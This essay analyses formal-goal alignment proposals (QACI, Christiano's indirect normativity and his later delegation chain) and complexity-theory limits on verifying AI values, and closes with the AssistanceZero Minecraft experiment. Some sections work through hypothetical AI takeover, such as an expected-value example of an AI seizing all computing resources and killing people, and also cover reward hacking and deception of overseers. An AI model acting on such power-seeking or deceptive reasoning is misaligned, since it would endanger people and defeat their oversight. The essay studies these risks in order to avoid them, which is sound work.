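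Many researchers have settled on less ambitious ideas of alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as a continuing process between people and machines. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that the most anyone can expect is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, the standard people apply to well-behaved humans and trained animals. That standard seems sensible for systems that people can correct, but it is too low for a powerful optimiser, whose search may find the rare plan that isn't acceptable.

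### Whether reflection would converge

A defense of formal goals against these objections has to rely mostly on reflection. This raises the questions of whether one person's views would settle after enough thought and whether different people would reach the same views. QACI could do without agreement between people if its builders chose a good person, but they would have to know who that was.

In one online discussion of QACI, a commenter raised the cases of Mao Zedong, whose policies led to a famine that killed tens of millions, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud in 2023. They may have had bad values, or good values but bad reasoning, and the commenter asked how QACI would deal with either problem. Faithfully extrapolating a person's values could preserve bad ones, and someone who reasons badly might also do so when reflecting on their values.

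A defender of the approach was 60 per cent confident that these two men and nearly everyone else would reach almost the same values if they were rational enough. The defender admitted that if they would not, it would matter enormously whose values the AI extrapolated, but said the likely candidates were alignment researchers, who tend to care about everyone. The commenter replied that people could have said the same about Bankman-Fried before his company collapsed. The defender said they would have been fairly comfortable with Bankman-Fried's extrapolated values. The commenter was uneasy even about their own, because someone living in an ordinary society may have different values once they control the universe, and gave the example of the young, idealistic Mao, who should not have trusted his older self.

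This is a good objection to QACI, because the person in the imagined week learns from the question that their answer may decide the future. They have the power of a ruler, even though they don't face the daily temptations of ruling.

The argument resumed in spring 2026 with the essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition). Its author thinks rulers commit many of their worst acts to stay in power. Without that need, Putin would still have friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty that most humans share. Even a vengeful ruler would probably punish his existing enemies rather than create trillions of copies of them to torture. The author was more than 90 per cent confident about Putin, but allowed that human values might diverge radically under reflection. The essay claims only that a bad person's extrapolated values would be much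 better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values.

Critics replied that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake. A believer who thinks justice requires a hell might still want one after losing faith in God. A selfish ruler might hoard the universe's resources and keep a small population at his mercy, leaving no vast, flourishing civilisation to outweigh the suffering. One critic considered Putin with a superhuman AI worse than extinction. Neither side had evidence about how thousands of years of reflection would change anyone. The author suggested a survey on whether people would want to keep false beliefs, but it would only measure what people want before they reflect.

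Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, gives more systematic reasons for doubt. People with very different moral views agree today that health and wealth are good, partly because both help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences would design very different lives. People also adjust their morals to fit in. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

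Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. QACI's chain of imagined weeks could be very long. If each week moved a person's views one unit in a random direction, after 10,000 weeks their views would typically be about √10,000 = 100 units from where they started. If each week's thinking also removed 1 per cent of the distance to some settled view, their views would typically stay within about 7 units of it.

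Reflection probably includes some correction of this kind, because people who notice a contradiction or a factual error have a reason to change their views in a particular direction. But two people could still settle towards different views. Superintelligent advisers could correct their mistakes about facts and logic and still leave them with different starting points and ideas of how to reflect.

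### Groups, procedures and judgement

The defender's hope of convergence is most plausible for disputes that depend on facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, in which case better information would lead them to agree. For disputes about what matters in itself, the defender assumes the convergence that critics question. The defender's figure leaves a 40 per cent chance that the choice of person determines almost everything.

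The commenter who doubted their own extrapolated values wanted people to first work out how philosophy makes progress and find better rules for discussion. People could then design a social process that most would have good reason to trust, and point the AI at that process. Supporters of formal goals can accept this, because a formula can refer to a group or a procedure as well as to one person. Coherent extrapolated volition already covers all of humankind, and the person in QACI may consult others.

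Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a very good future is compromise between groups that only partly agree. Compromise answers the complaint that one person's tastes would rule the universe, and it doesn't require everyone to agree eventually. If one group wants distant galaxies full of happy people and another wants the Earth left wild, both can have nearly everything they want. But if the second group regards filling the galaxies as an atrocity, no division will satisfy both.

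A procedure still needs rules about who takes part and how much each person counts. Großmann objects that a fair process only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining fairness, and Spizzirri makes a similar point about rules for settling conflicts between values. Both are right, but moving the problem can make it easier, since people who disagree about almost everything often accept the same election. They accept it partly because they can win the next one, and a permanent goal would remove that chance. Also, nobody has yet designed the trusted process the commenter wants, so a formula can't refer to it.

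Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would abandon the single goal. They want many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role, such as that of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate those standards. This requires much less agreement than a goal for everything, but every system must remain weak enough, or well behaved enough, for the standards to bind it.

Supporters of formal goals can fairly reply that every alternative also relies on somebody's judgement. Negotiated standards depend on the negotiators, and an AI that develops its values among people depends on which people it meets. Doing nothing leaves the choice to whoever builds a powerful AI first. This reply works against anyone who demands a method free of human judgement, but it is a poor answer to the commenter, who wanted judgement that other people could check. People can renegotiate an assistant's standards next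 year if they turn out badly. QACI takes its judgement from imagined weeks that nobody will observe, and gives it to a machine designed to protect it from change.

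## Whether an AI can pursue a goal it cannot compute

Even if everyone agreed whose reflection should count, no machine could carry it out. QACI refers to every world a program could generate, and other formal goals refer to people who think for as long as they like with unlimited computers. Many people at first object that an AI can't pursue a number it can't calculate. Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal faced this objection early, and he later changed his definition partly because of one version of it.

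### Christiano's 2012 definition

The goal that Christiano defined starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain. *Superintelligence 21*, notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that researchers would record a real brain in great detail, and the definition would pick out the simplest model that fits the recordings. The researchers can write this definition without finding the model, because the definition only has to include the recordings and a description of the search that would find it.

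The definition then gives the modelled person an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. In the forum discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano said it would be enough to describe mathematically either a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) or the programming language Python with unlimited memory. He expected the person to begin by creating a pleasant place to work and some colleagues, who might be copies of the person or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Together they could take as long as they liked to decide what should happen in the real world.

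Finally, the person outputs a single number, and the AI acts to make that number as high as possible. The AI can affect the output even though nobody runs the process, because the people inside the process can simulate the real world, including the AI, and see what it does. If they would output 0.9 on finding it building hospitals and 0.1 on finding it turning cities into paperclips, then the AI's choice determines which number the process would produce. The people could also reward the AI for replacing itself with a better design, so the first AI would not need to be good in every respect.

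One commenter worried that the AI could also use this link to influence the people who simulate it, until they chose an output that was easy to increase. Another replied that those people should treat the AI like any other dangerous program and refuse to simulate it until they knew how to do so safely.

A careless person could also start a calculation that never ends, so the process would have no output. Christiano suggested stopping any calculation that ran for more than, say, a million years. But he wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long calculations eventually, which rules out any fixed limit. A commenter proposed adding an instruction that reports whether a given program will ever stop. No real program can do this for every program, so the addition would turn an intractable goal into an uncomputable one. The commenter thought it would make the AI's task only a little harder.

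### Acting on an estimate

The reply to the whole objection, made in the same discussion, was that an AI following the output of some enormous program does not have to run the program, "only to reason about the likely outputs". It could therefore start on weak hardware. *The formal goal is a pointer* gave the same answer to critics of QACI in 2024.

People often refer to things they can't inspect. A reader of the 2024 post gave the example of "the contents of the box in front of me", which picks out definite objects even for someone who has no idea what they are. *Superintelligence 21* compares the AI to somebody who wants to help a friend but doesn't yet know what she needs, and who can act on a best guess while finding out more. Bostrom (2014) discussed the even more indirect "Hail Mary" approach, in which an AI would serve the values of AIs that other civilisations might have built. It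 would have to guess those values without ever hearing from those AIs.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in terms of expected utility. The utility of a world is how good its author would judge it to be after idealised reflection, and the AI should take the action with the highest utility on average, given what it knows. Suppose an AI has to choose between actions A and B, and the formula gives 1 to whichever one reflection would favour and 0 to the other. If the AI is 90 per cent sure that reflection would favour A, then

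Expected score of A = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Expected score of B = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

The AI can choose A without running any of the reflection. A less certain AI may do better to look for evidence first. If it is 60 per cent sure of A, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6. If it could become 95 per cent sure of the right answer by questioning people, and the delay would lose it 0.05, asking first has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so it should ask.

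An AI that cannot get any evidence about the result stays at 50 per cent and expects 0.5 from either action. Its goal is still well defined but does not help it choose between the two actions.

The approach therefore depends on whether the AI can find evidence about what the process would conclude. *The formal goal is a pointer* assumes that if people know a process leads to their considered values, "the AI will know that as well". In 2012 Christiano expressed the same hope more cautiously. He argued that people can reason about the output of his process, so an AI as smart as they are should be able to as well, perhaps by realising it can learn about the process by watching or asking people. He said the "sketchy part" was the step where the AI draws mathematical conclusions from observing the world.

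One commenter thought the process might be chaotic, because the person's first decisions about their surroundings would affect all the later ones. Chaos would prevent detailed predictions, but many useful predictions are general. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but can be confident that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, an AI could be confident that almost any course of reflection would condemn torture, even if it had no idea what that reflection would recommend for distant galaxies.

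### Logical uncertainty

These estimates are unusual because the formula already determines the value being estimated. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will print. The output might depend on a coin toss they didn't see, which they can't work out by thinking, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which they can. The second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty.

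Standard probability theory has no room for it. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from every other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so

P(φ) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1

An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be certain of φ before doing any arithmetic. Real mathematicians don't reason like this. When a mathematician proved a bound on the gap between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to trust the twin prime conjecture more, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

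A logical inductor is a program that treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. A slow theorem prover outputs results one after another, while a growing collection of simple trading programs searches for mistakes in the prices.

Suppose a share in "this program outputs 0" costs 70 cents and a share in "this program outputs 1" costs 60. A trader that sells one of each receives $1.30 and pays out at most $1, because the claims can't both be true, so it makes at least 30 cents whatever the program outputs. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited money while risking a limited amount.

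Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner that meets this one condition has many other desirable properties. Its probabilities converge and become consistent in the long run. It learns to recognise many patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. If no fast method predicts the distant digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular distant digit is 7. This supports the pointer reply in principle, since a reasoner with limited computing power can hold sensible probabilities about calculations it hasn't done.

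But Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use, and they describe the running time as "abysmal." A logical inductor also doesn't select which calculations to run next, as an AI with a deadline must. Nor can anyone calculate in general how long it will take to reach a good estimate. If a program could calculate a day by which the price of any provable claim would rise above 99 cents and stay there, and likewise for 99.9 cents and so on, we could use those deadlines to test whether any claim is provable, because the price of an unprovable claim would eventually miss one. No program can perform that test for all claims, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

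A further difficulty applies only to goals defined by reflection. The inductor gets better at predicting the digits of π because the theorem prover keeps proving what earlier digits are, but nobody will establish in any realistic time what a person would conclude after 10,000 years of thought. An AI could check its predictions of what people conclude in an afternoon and extrapolate from those, but no theorem establishes when the extrapolation would become accurate. The AI would also have to combine mathematics with observation. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of the shares could be about images from a webcam, but leave that idea for later work.

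Trained systems lack the same feedback. In an exchange some years after the 2012 proposal, Kosoy told Christiano that people learn their sense of which mathematical statements are true from statements with short proofs or refutations, and that this sense would do badly on others. Worst-case theorems can make that doubt more precise. Christiano agreed that no obvious training method would work, and said this was why he was pessimistic about such abstract goals. He still thought that a person could try their best to increase the output of an immensely long reflection, and that an AI that did the same might be good enough. It would need to be very skilled only at more immediate tasks, such as gathering resources, where ordinary feedback is available.

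### Whether the AI would understand its own goal

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime participant in alignment debates, extended the objection by arguing that an AI might become able to gain power before it could reason about such an abstract definition.

A thought experiment in the 2012 discussion, apparently his, uses a cryptographic hash, which is a kind of fingerprint for a file. Anyone with the file can compute the hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash alone. Suppose the definition contains only a hash of the brain recordings and an instruction to search all possible recordings until one matches. A computer with unlimited power would find the match, so the definition still leads to the same number. People who know where the hash came from can infer that the person whose brain was recorded would probably condemn torture, but an AI that has only the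 definition can't infer this unless it can break the hash.

The example shows that an AI can be as clever as its builders and still know far less about its goal, because much of what they know comes from having made the formula. It might catch up by learning its own history. If it found out that the builders had scanned a volunteer called Nora and hashed the result, it could study Nora, or people like her. Christiano replied that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or ask people directly. The commenter answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, which seemed implausible with its initial computing power. The commenter also thought it unclear what the AI would ask, or how people could answer, since they didn't know how to define torture mathematically.

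Later progress has weakened part of this argument. Language models predict what people say and, as Barnett argued, judge everyday situations about as well as a typical person. A powerful AI would very likely have a usable model of humans well before it could take over the world. Whether it would connect this model with the formula is much less certain. A system that searches for high-scoring answers would have to recognise that several pages of mathematics describe people like those it already models, and use that knowledge to guide its search.

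QACI makes the connection harder because Leake's boxed AI can't watch people or ask them anything. It also makes the connection easier because the formula includes two supporting files, which contain a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. A solver could learn a great deal about humans from these files if it treated them as evidence about the worlds in the formula rather than as meaningless strings of digits.

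Christiano eventually accepted Dai's point. In the discussion of a report Christiano worked on in 2021, Dai asked which problems with the 2012 definition the report's new version was meant to solve. Christiano first gave the objection Dai had raised at the time, that an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about the old definition. He also had a smaller worry that the imaginary people would live so differently from anyone real that they might reach bad conclusions.

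### A definition made of easier questions

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, is mostly about getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. In its running example, an AI guards a diamond. The AI may know that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, while the owner still sees the diamond in place on the screen. An appendix discusses how people could use the AI's honest answers to direct a powerful AI, assuming researchers have solved this problem for clear questions, such as whether the diamond is still there.

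Suppose Priya's AI is deciding whether to lock a door. She can't judge how this will affect the distant future, but she can ask what will happen to her over the next 24 hours. In one possible future she has eaten, and in the other she has missed a meal. She decides which of these two Priyas she would rather trust with the next decision. That Priya chooses a successor in the same way from the futures the AI is considering, and so on:

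H₀ → H₁ → H₂ → … → H(limit)

H₀ is Priya today, and each arrow is a choice of delegate. By default she picks a near-future version of herself, but she could pick someone else if she were about to die or thought that person would decide more wisely. After very many steps, the last delegate may understand things Priya can't. The AI takes the action it predicts that delegate would like best.

Nobody runs this chain either, but the report gives reasons to think an AI could reason about it. Each step concerns ordinary people and whether they are safe and well. Every power-seeking AI has to think about a similarly long sequence, since it gathers resources for later copies of itself, which will gather more for still later copies. The AI also doesn't need to know what the distant delegates will want. It only has to keep people safe, acquire influence that would be useful for many purposes, and wait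 for them to decide. If the far future is too hard for any AI to influence, an aligned AI loses nothing by ignoring it.

The plan assumes that people can be kept safe and fairly happy at little cost during this process, and that they are content for AIs to wait while they decide. Errors could also build up along the chain. At one step a day, 10,000 steps take about 27 years. If each step had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of passing the decision to someone whose values had gone wrong, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The report's answer is that life without AI is no different, because people's choices today always shape who they will be tomorrow.

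That comparison is less reassuring when somebody is deliberately looking for ways to change people. The report describes a brilliant marketer who makes a ten-second advert that leads its viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Comparing the viewer from one day to the next would reveal nothing wrong. The proposed remedy is to consider many adverts the viewer could just as easily have seen, and notice that hardly any of them have this result. The AI would then have to work out what would have happened in cases that never arose, which, according to the report, could remain an unsolved problem.

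Christiano's new definition is also much less formal, and according to the report it isn't meant to be fully precise. People would ask the AI questions in ordinary language, and the scheme depends on a trained system that understands those questions and answers honestly. Leake wanted to avoid this reliance on words, so even if the revision works, it is poor evidence that anyone can make a purely mathematical goal tractable.

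### Dai's doubts about the revision

Dai wasn't convinced that the new questions would be easy. Each delegate picks a favourite from many possible futures, so the chain may end in a world that the AI considers very improbable. For example, if each delegate picked one of ten equally likely futures, the world reached after ten steps would have a probability of one in ten billion. A power-seeking AI has to predict likely futures well, but it doesn't need to reason well about worlds this improbable, and their strange features might make them too hard for it.

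Christiano replied that he imagined delegates as similar as possible to the people who would really exist. He was "scared about very alien humans", partly because an AI would find them hard to reason about. He added that the AI would think about the delegates very abstractly and couldn't predict any particular thing they would say. This only partly answers Dai, because the delegates choose their successors and may prefer ones who have changed a lot.

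Dai also asked how to get the last delegate's opinion about what an AI should do today, when that person is busy with their own life. The AI could imagine copying them into a virtual room and explaining the situation, but the copy would then know that it was not in the real world, which Christiano wanted to avoid. He proposed asking people only what they wanted for their own future. If the AI could not provide it, perhaps because it had gathered too few resources, that failure would count against the earlier actions that led to it. The people would not know that their answers had this effect.

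Christiano doubted that the strongest form of this idea could work. People may become wiser and realise that something in their past was bad. If they say so, the AI will choose a different past and they will never exist, so anyone who values their own life has a reason to say that all is well. He had no clear way of handling this, though he thought many other approaches had worse versions of the problem, or avoided it only by being vague about what values are.

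### Seizing resources to compute the goal

An AI that can't calculate its goal has a reason to acquire more computers. A commenter warned in 2012 that Christiano's AI "might eat the universe" if it needed that much computing power. Another coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system whose goal is correct but too complicated for it to understand at first. Such a system may do terrible things before it understands its goal, and it may never fully understand it.

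The earlier example can show when this would happen. Suppose the AI that is stuck at 50 per cent between A and B has another option. It can seize every computer and power station, killing everyone in the process, and then work out exactly what reflection would say. Let q be the probability, by its own estimate, that reflection would condemn the killing. If the formula gives 0 in that case and 1 otherwise,

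Expected score of seizing everything = 1 − q

The AI expects a score of 0.5 if it leaves people alone, so it will seize everything if q, the probability that reflection would condemn the killing, is below 0.5. An AI that is 90 per cent sure of A will seize everything only if q is below 0.1. An AI that is 99 per cent sure reflection would condemn the killing expects a score of only 0.01 from seizing everything, so it will leave people alone.

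This is encouraging, because "people would object to being killed" is about the safest guess there is about what people would conclude on reflection. One participant in the 2012 discussion argued that an AI able to work out that it should take over the world could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. The participant worried more that the AI would have too little computing power to achieve anything.

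Dai described the dangerous case, in which the AI is good at gaining power but can't make sense of the formula. More resources help with almost any goal, so the AI can see the advantage of seizing them even if it has no idea what q should be. Calculation could do harm even if the AI seizes nothing, because a detailed simulation may be the most accurate way to predict people, and the simulated people might suffer. A commenter on *Superintelligence 21* objected to the Hail Mary approach for this reason.

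Builders would therefore need protection that works before the AI understands its goal. Leake relies on the box for this. When a reader raised the problem again in 2024, the defender of QACI suggested adapting Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle", under which an AI should first do no harm. The defender hoped the adapted principle could avoid referring directly to anyone's values or beliefs, but didn't say how an AI would then recognise harm.

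The pointer reply defeats the objection in its usual form. An AI can pursue a goal without computing it, and it makes little difference whether the goal is intractable or strictly uncomputable. But the reply assumes that the AI will understand what its formula refers to, and that it will do so before it can do anything irreversible. AIs that understand people well make the first assumption more plausible than it was in 2012. The second depends on the order in which an AI acquires its abilities, which neither the definition of QACI nor that of Christiano's original goal controls.

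## What complexity theory shows about specifying and checking values

An AI may be able to act on a good guess about a goal it can't compute. But people would still want to check the AI before switching it on, and the AI would need enough information to guess well. Critics cite theorems from computer science that seem to rule out both. How much each theorem matters for a real machine depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions.

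### Why no program can check every program

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as ever printing the word "yes". The only exceptions are trivial properties, which every program has or none has. The theorem covers what a program does, so properties of the code itself, such as the number of lines, can still be easy to check.

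*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to inner alignment. The paper assumes that we already have a judge, a function that takes an AI's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. Suppose there is also a verifier, V, which reads the code of any AI and reports whether the judge would approve everything that AI does. A programmer could then build an AI that runs V on its own code and produces something the judge rejects if V reports that it is aligned, but only acceptable outputs if V reports that it is misaligned. V is wrong about this AI either way, so no such verifier can exist.

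The argument depends on V having to work for any AI, but developers choose which program to build and can choose one they know how to check. No program can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop, but it is easy to see that a program that only adds two numbers and prints the sum will stop. Melo and colleagues make this reply themselves, and recommend starting with a few components that have proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties.

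Melo and colleagues' simplest example is a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops. If the input has L bits, a checker can in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. But even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to test. They therefore suggest a filter that applies the judge to each output as it is produced and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. An agent that runs in a loop also needs a counter that forces it to stop, because otherwise it might never produce an output for the judge to assess.

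Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter leaves the judge as the main difficulty. This is a serious problem for QACI, because its formula would have to be the judge and nobody can compute it. An approximate judge could replace it, but the guarantee would then cover only what the approximation accepts.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that finite, halting machines don't restore the general guarantee. He accepts that a checker can in principle examine one finite system at one moment, though the check may take too long to be practical. But an AI that rewrites itself keeps becoming a different system, and he proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He argues that a supervising AI doesn't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general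 AI would need auditing too. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

Gumbau Mezquita's proof about rewriting applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting process, so the same reply is available. Designers can restrict which rewrites they allow. If an AI could change any part of itself except an output filter, the filter would still block everything it was built to block, however much the AI's behaviour changed. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but an AI that couldn't rewrite its filter could still be extremely capable. This matters for Orthogonal because Leake expects the first AI to launch a better one. A theorem about arbitrary successors doesn't rule out a proof about the particular successor that AI builds, though someone or something would have to find the proof.

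### How much information a goal needs

Checking an AI also requires a standard to check it against, and supplying one can take a lot of work. For example, Omar's household robot has to learn when he is happy for it to enter a room. This depends on whether the door is closed, whether anyone is asleep and whether he has guests, which gives 2³ = 8 possible situations. Omar could approve or disapprove of the robot entering in each one, so he could have any of 2⁸ = 256 possible goals. If the robot can't infer his answer about one situation from his answers about the others, it has to ask about all eight.

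Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations Omar has to be asked about. With 20 features there are more than a million, and at ten seconds each he would be answering day and night for four months.

Most people's wishes are more orderly than this. If each feature makes Omar more or less willing by a fixed amount, the robot needs one number for each feature and one for his starting willingness. If pairs of features can interact, so that a closed door matters more when someone is asleep, the robot also needs a number for each pair.

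| Features | Numbers needed if features act separately | If pairs can interact | If every combination can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

Nobody knows which of these columns best describes human values, and the force of the next set of theorems depends on it.

Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how much people and AIs have to communicate before they agree. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) introduced the approach, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gave the final bounds.

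His model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective gives a score from 0 to 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents have different private information and may start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε. For example, if ε is 0.1 and Omar expects a privacy score of 0.8 while the robot expects 0.5, they don't yet agree. The model allows a small probability, δ, of failure.

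Nayebi proved that in the worst case, whatever method the agents use, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

With 10 objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 10 × 25 × 6.6, or about 1,660 bits, ignoring a constant factor. Doubling the number of objectives would double the figure, and doubling the number of agents would quadruple it. The bound applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

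The number of bits required is also quite small for most values of M, the number of objectives. A million objectives and two agents give about 27 million bits, roughly the size of one large photo file. The number becomes unmanageable when there are close to as many objectives as possible states, as in the last column of Omar's table. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable, but this follows only if human values are that numerous and unrelated, which the theorem doesn't show.

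He also proved a larger bound for agents that change their minds gradually and begin by establishing shared starting beliefs. The communication they need also grows in proportion to D, which can be enormous. He gives a method by which they can still reach agreement, using a number of messages that likewise grows in proportion to D.

Agents with limited computing power may need many more steps. Nayebi calculates that two such agents, with one objective and a very loose tolerance, could need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. But this figure is an upper limit for one method, which makes the agents' conversation almost indistinguishable from one between perfect reasoners. Other methods might need far fewer steps.

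Nayebi's result about rare events is more worrying. When agents learn by random sampling, the number of samples they need can grow in inverse proportion to the size of the difference they are trying to detect. If something goes wrong in one situation in a million, a tester who picks situations at random will need about a million tries to find it. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large worlds, because finite testing will always miss some bad states. The theorem shows only that testers will miss these states, and whether an AI exploits them depends on how hard it searches.

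He recommends choosing a small set of values that people can agree on, and delegating the others or introducing them gradually. His own proposed set concerns corrigibility. He also recommends that testers concentrate on situations where a mistake would be dangerous, instead of covering everything equally. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Position* about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements. They argue that no such system can closely represent diverse values, remain tractable, and withstand both attacks and changed conditions at the same time.

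QACI still faces this burden when it points to a person instead of listing values, because the AI has to get the information from somewhere. Nayebi's bounds also cover only agreement, and agents can agree because they share the same mistake.

### Following rules and maximising consequences

An AI that knows its goal still has to work out what to do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) compares how much computation different moral theories require and finds that most of the problems they pose are intractable.

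Stenseke considers an AI that judges actions by their consequences, and generously assumes that it can ask an oracle how good the outcome of any plan would be. Choosing the best of n single actions then takes n questions. Plans that combine actions are harder, because two actions can have a very different value together than apart. For example, two medicines may each help a patient but be fatal in combination. With four possible actions, the AI has 15 plans to compare, or 64 if order matters. With ten, it has 1,023, or nearly ten million if order matters. If any plan can have any value, the AI has to ask about all of them, because one it skipped might be the best.

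A real AI has no oracle and has to predict the outcomes itself. Stenseke considers Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. The calculation is easy if the causes form a simple chain. Finding the best strategy is harder still when the AI can observe only part of the situation. That problem is generally intractable if the AI has a deadline and undecidable if it has none.

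Following rules seems to take much less computation. A machine that stored the right action for every situation would only have to look it up. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that checking a plan against rules about actions takes time proportional to the plan's size, while checking it by utilitarian standards is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP.

But rules can take a lot of work to write or apply. For a driverless car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, whereas a robot in a classroom could cause harm in far more ways. Either the people who write its rules have to foresee those harms, or the robot has to predict the consequences of its actions itself. Rules save computation when the robot acts because people have already done the thinking, and advocates of indirect normativity doubt that anyone can do enough of it in advance.

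Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He concentrates on exact solutions, partly because moral theories require the best action, not just a good one. In his opening example, someone at a salad bar with 30 ingredients would need about 34 years to imagine every possible salad at one a second, yet people assemble good salads in a minute or two. Stenseke agrees that many problems that are intractable to solve exactly can be approximated quickly. Leake's AI needs only an action with a high score, so the impossibility of perfection is a weak objection to it. Problems that resist even approximation are a better objection, but only if the difficult cases occur in the real world. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, also propose analysing moral problems by the computation they require, instead of using the usual fixed rules or value functions.

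Better algorithms could weaken only some of these results. A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that it is intractable only if P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. Rice's theorem, Nayebi's lower bounds and the count of questions to the oracle don't rest on unproved conjectures, so no new algorithm can overturn them.

### A helper that has to guess the goal

All these results concern the worst case, and an experiment in the video game Minecraft suggests that ordinary cases can be far easier. It used an assistance game, in which a person and an AI act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The AI therefore has a reason to find out what the person wants. Finding the AI's best strategy is a decision problem of the kind Stenseke describes, where the AI sees only part of the situation. Earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible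 goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the blueprint of a house and builds it from ten types of block on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, with help from an assistant that can't see the blueprint. Both earn a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either makes a mistake.

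A standard learning method failed almost completely. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. It contributed slightly more, but they warned that such a reward could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

The successful method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network estimates the probability of each block type in each position and predicts what the person will do next. During training, a search uses these predictions to find helpful moves. The block probabilities take 11,000 numbers, so the network doesn't have to consider 10⁴⁰⁰ houses one by one. Omar's robot reduces its computation in the same way when the features act separately.

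The assistant also needed a model of how people build, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions and combined imitation of their moves with planning. This model included an assumption about how behaviour relates to goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues then used the model as a simulated person to test each assistant on houses that were not used in its training.

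| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the simulated person's work by about 27 per cent. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

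This is good evidence that a huge number of possible goals doesn't by itself make the right one too hard to infer. Houses have floors, walls and roofs, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks, and it can dig a foundation before it knows much about the house. Human values probably have some similar structure, or people could not predict one another's wishes as well as they do.

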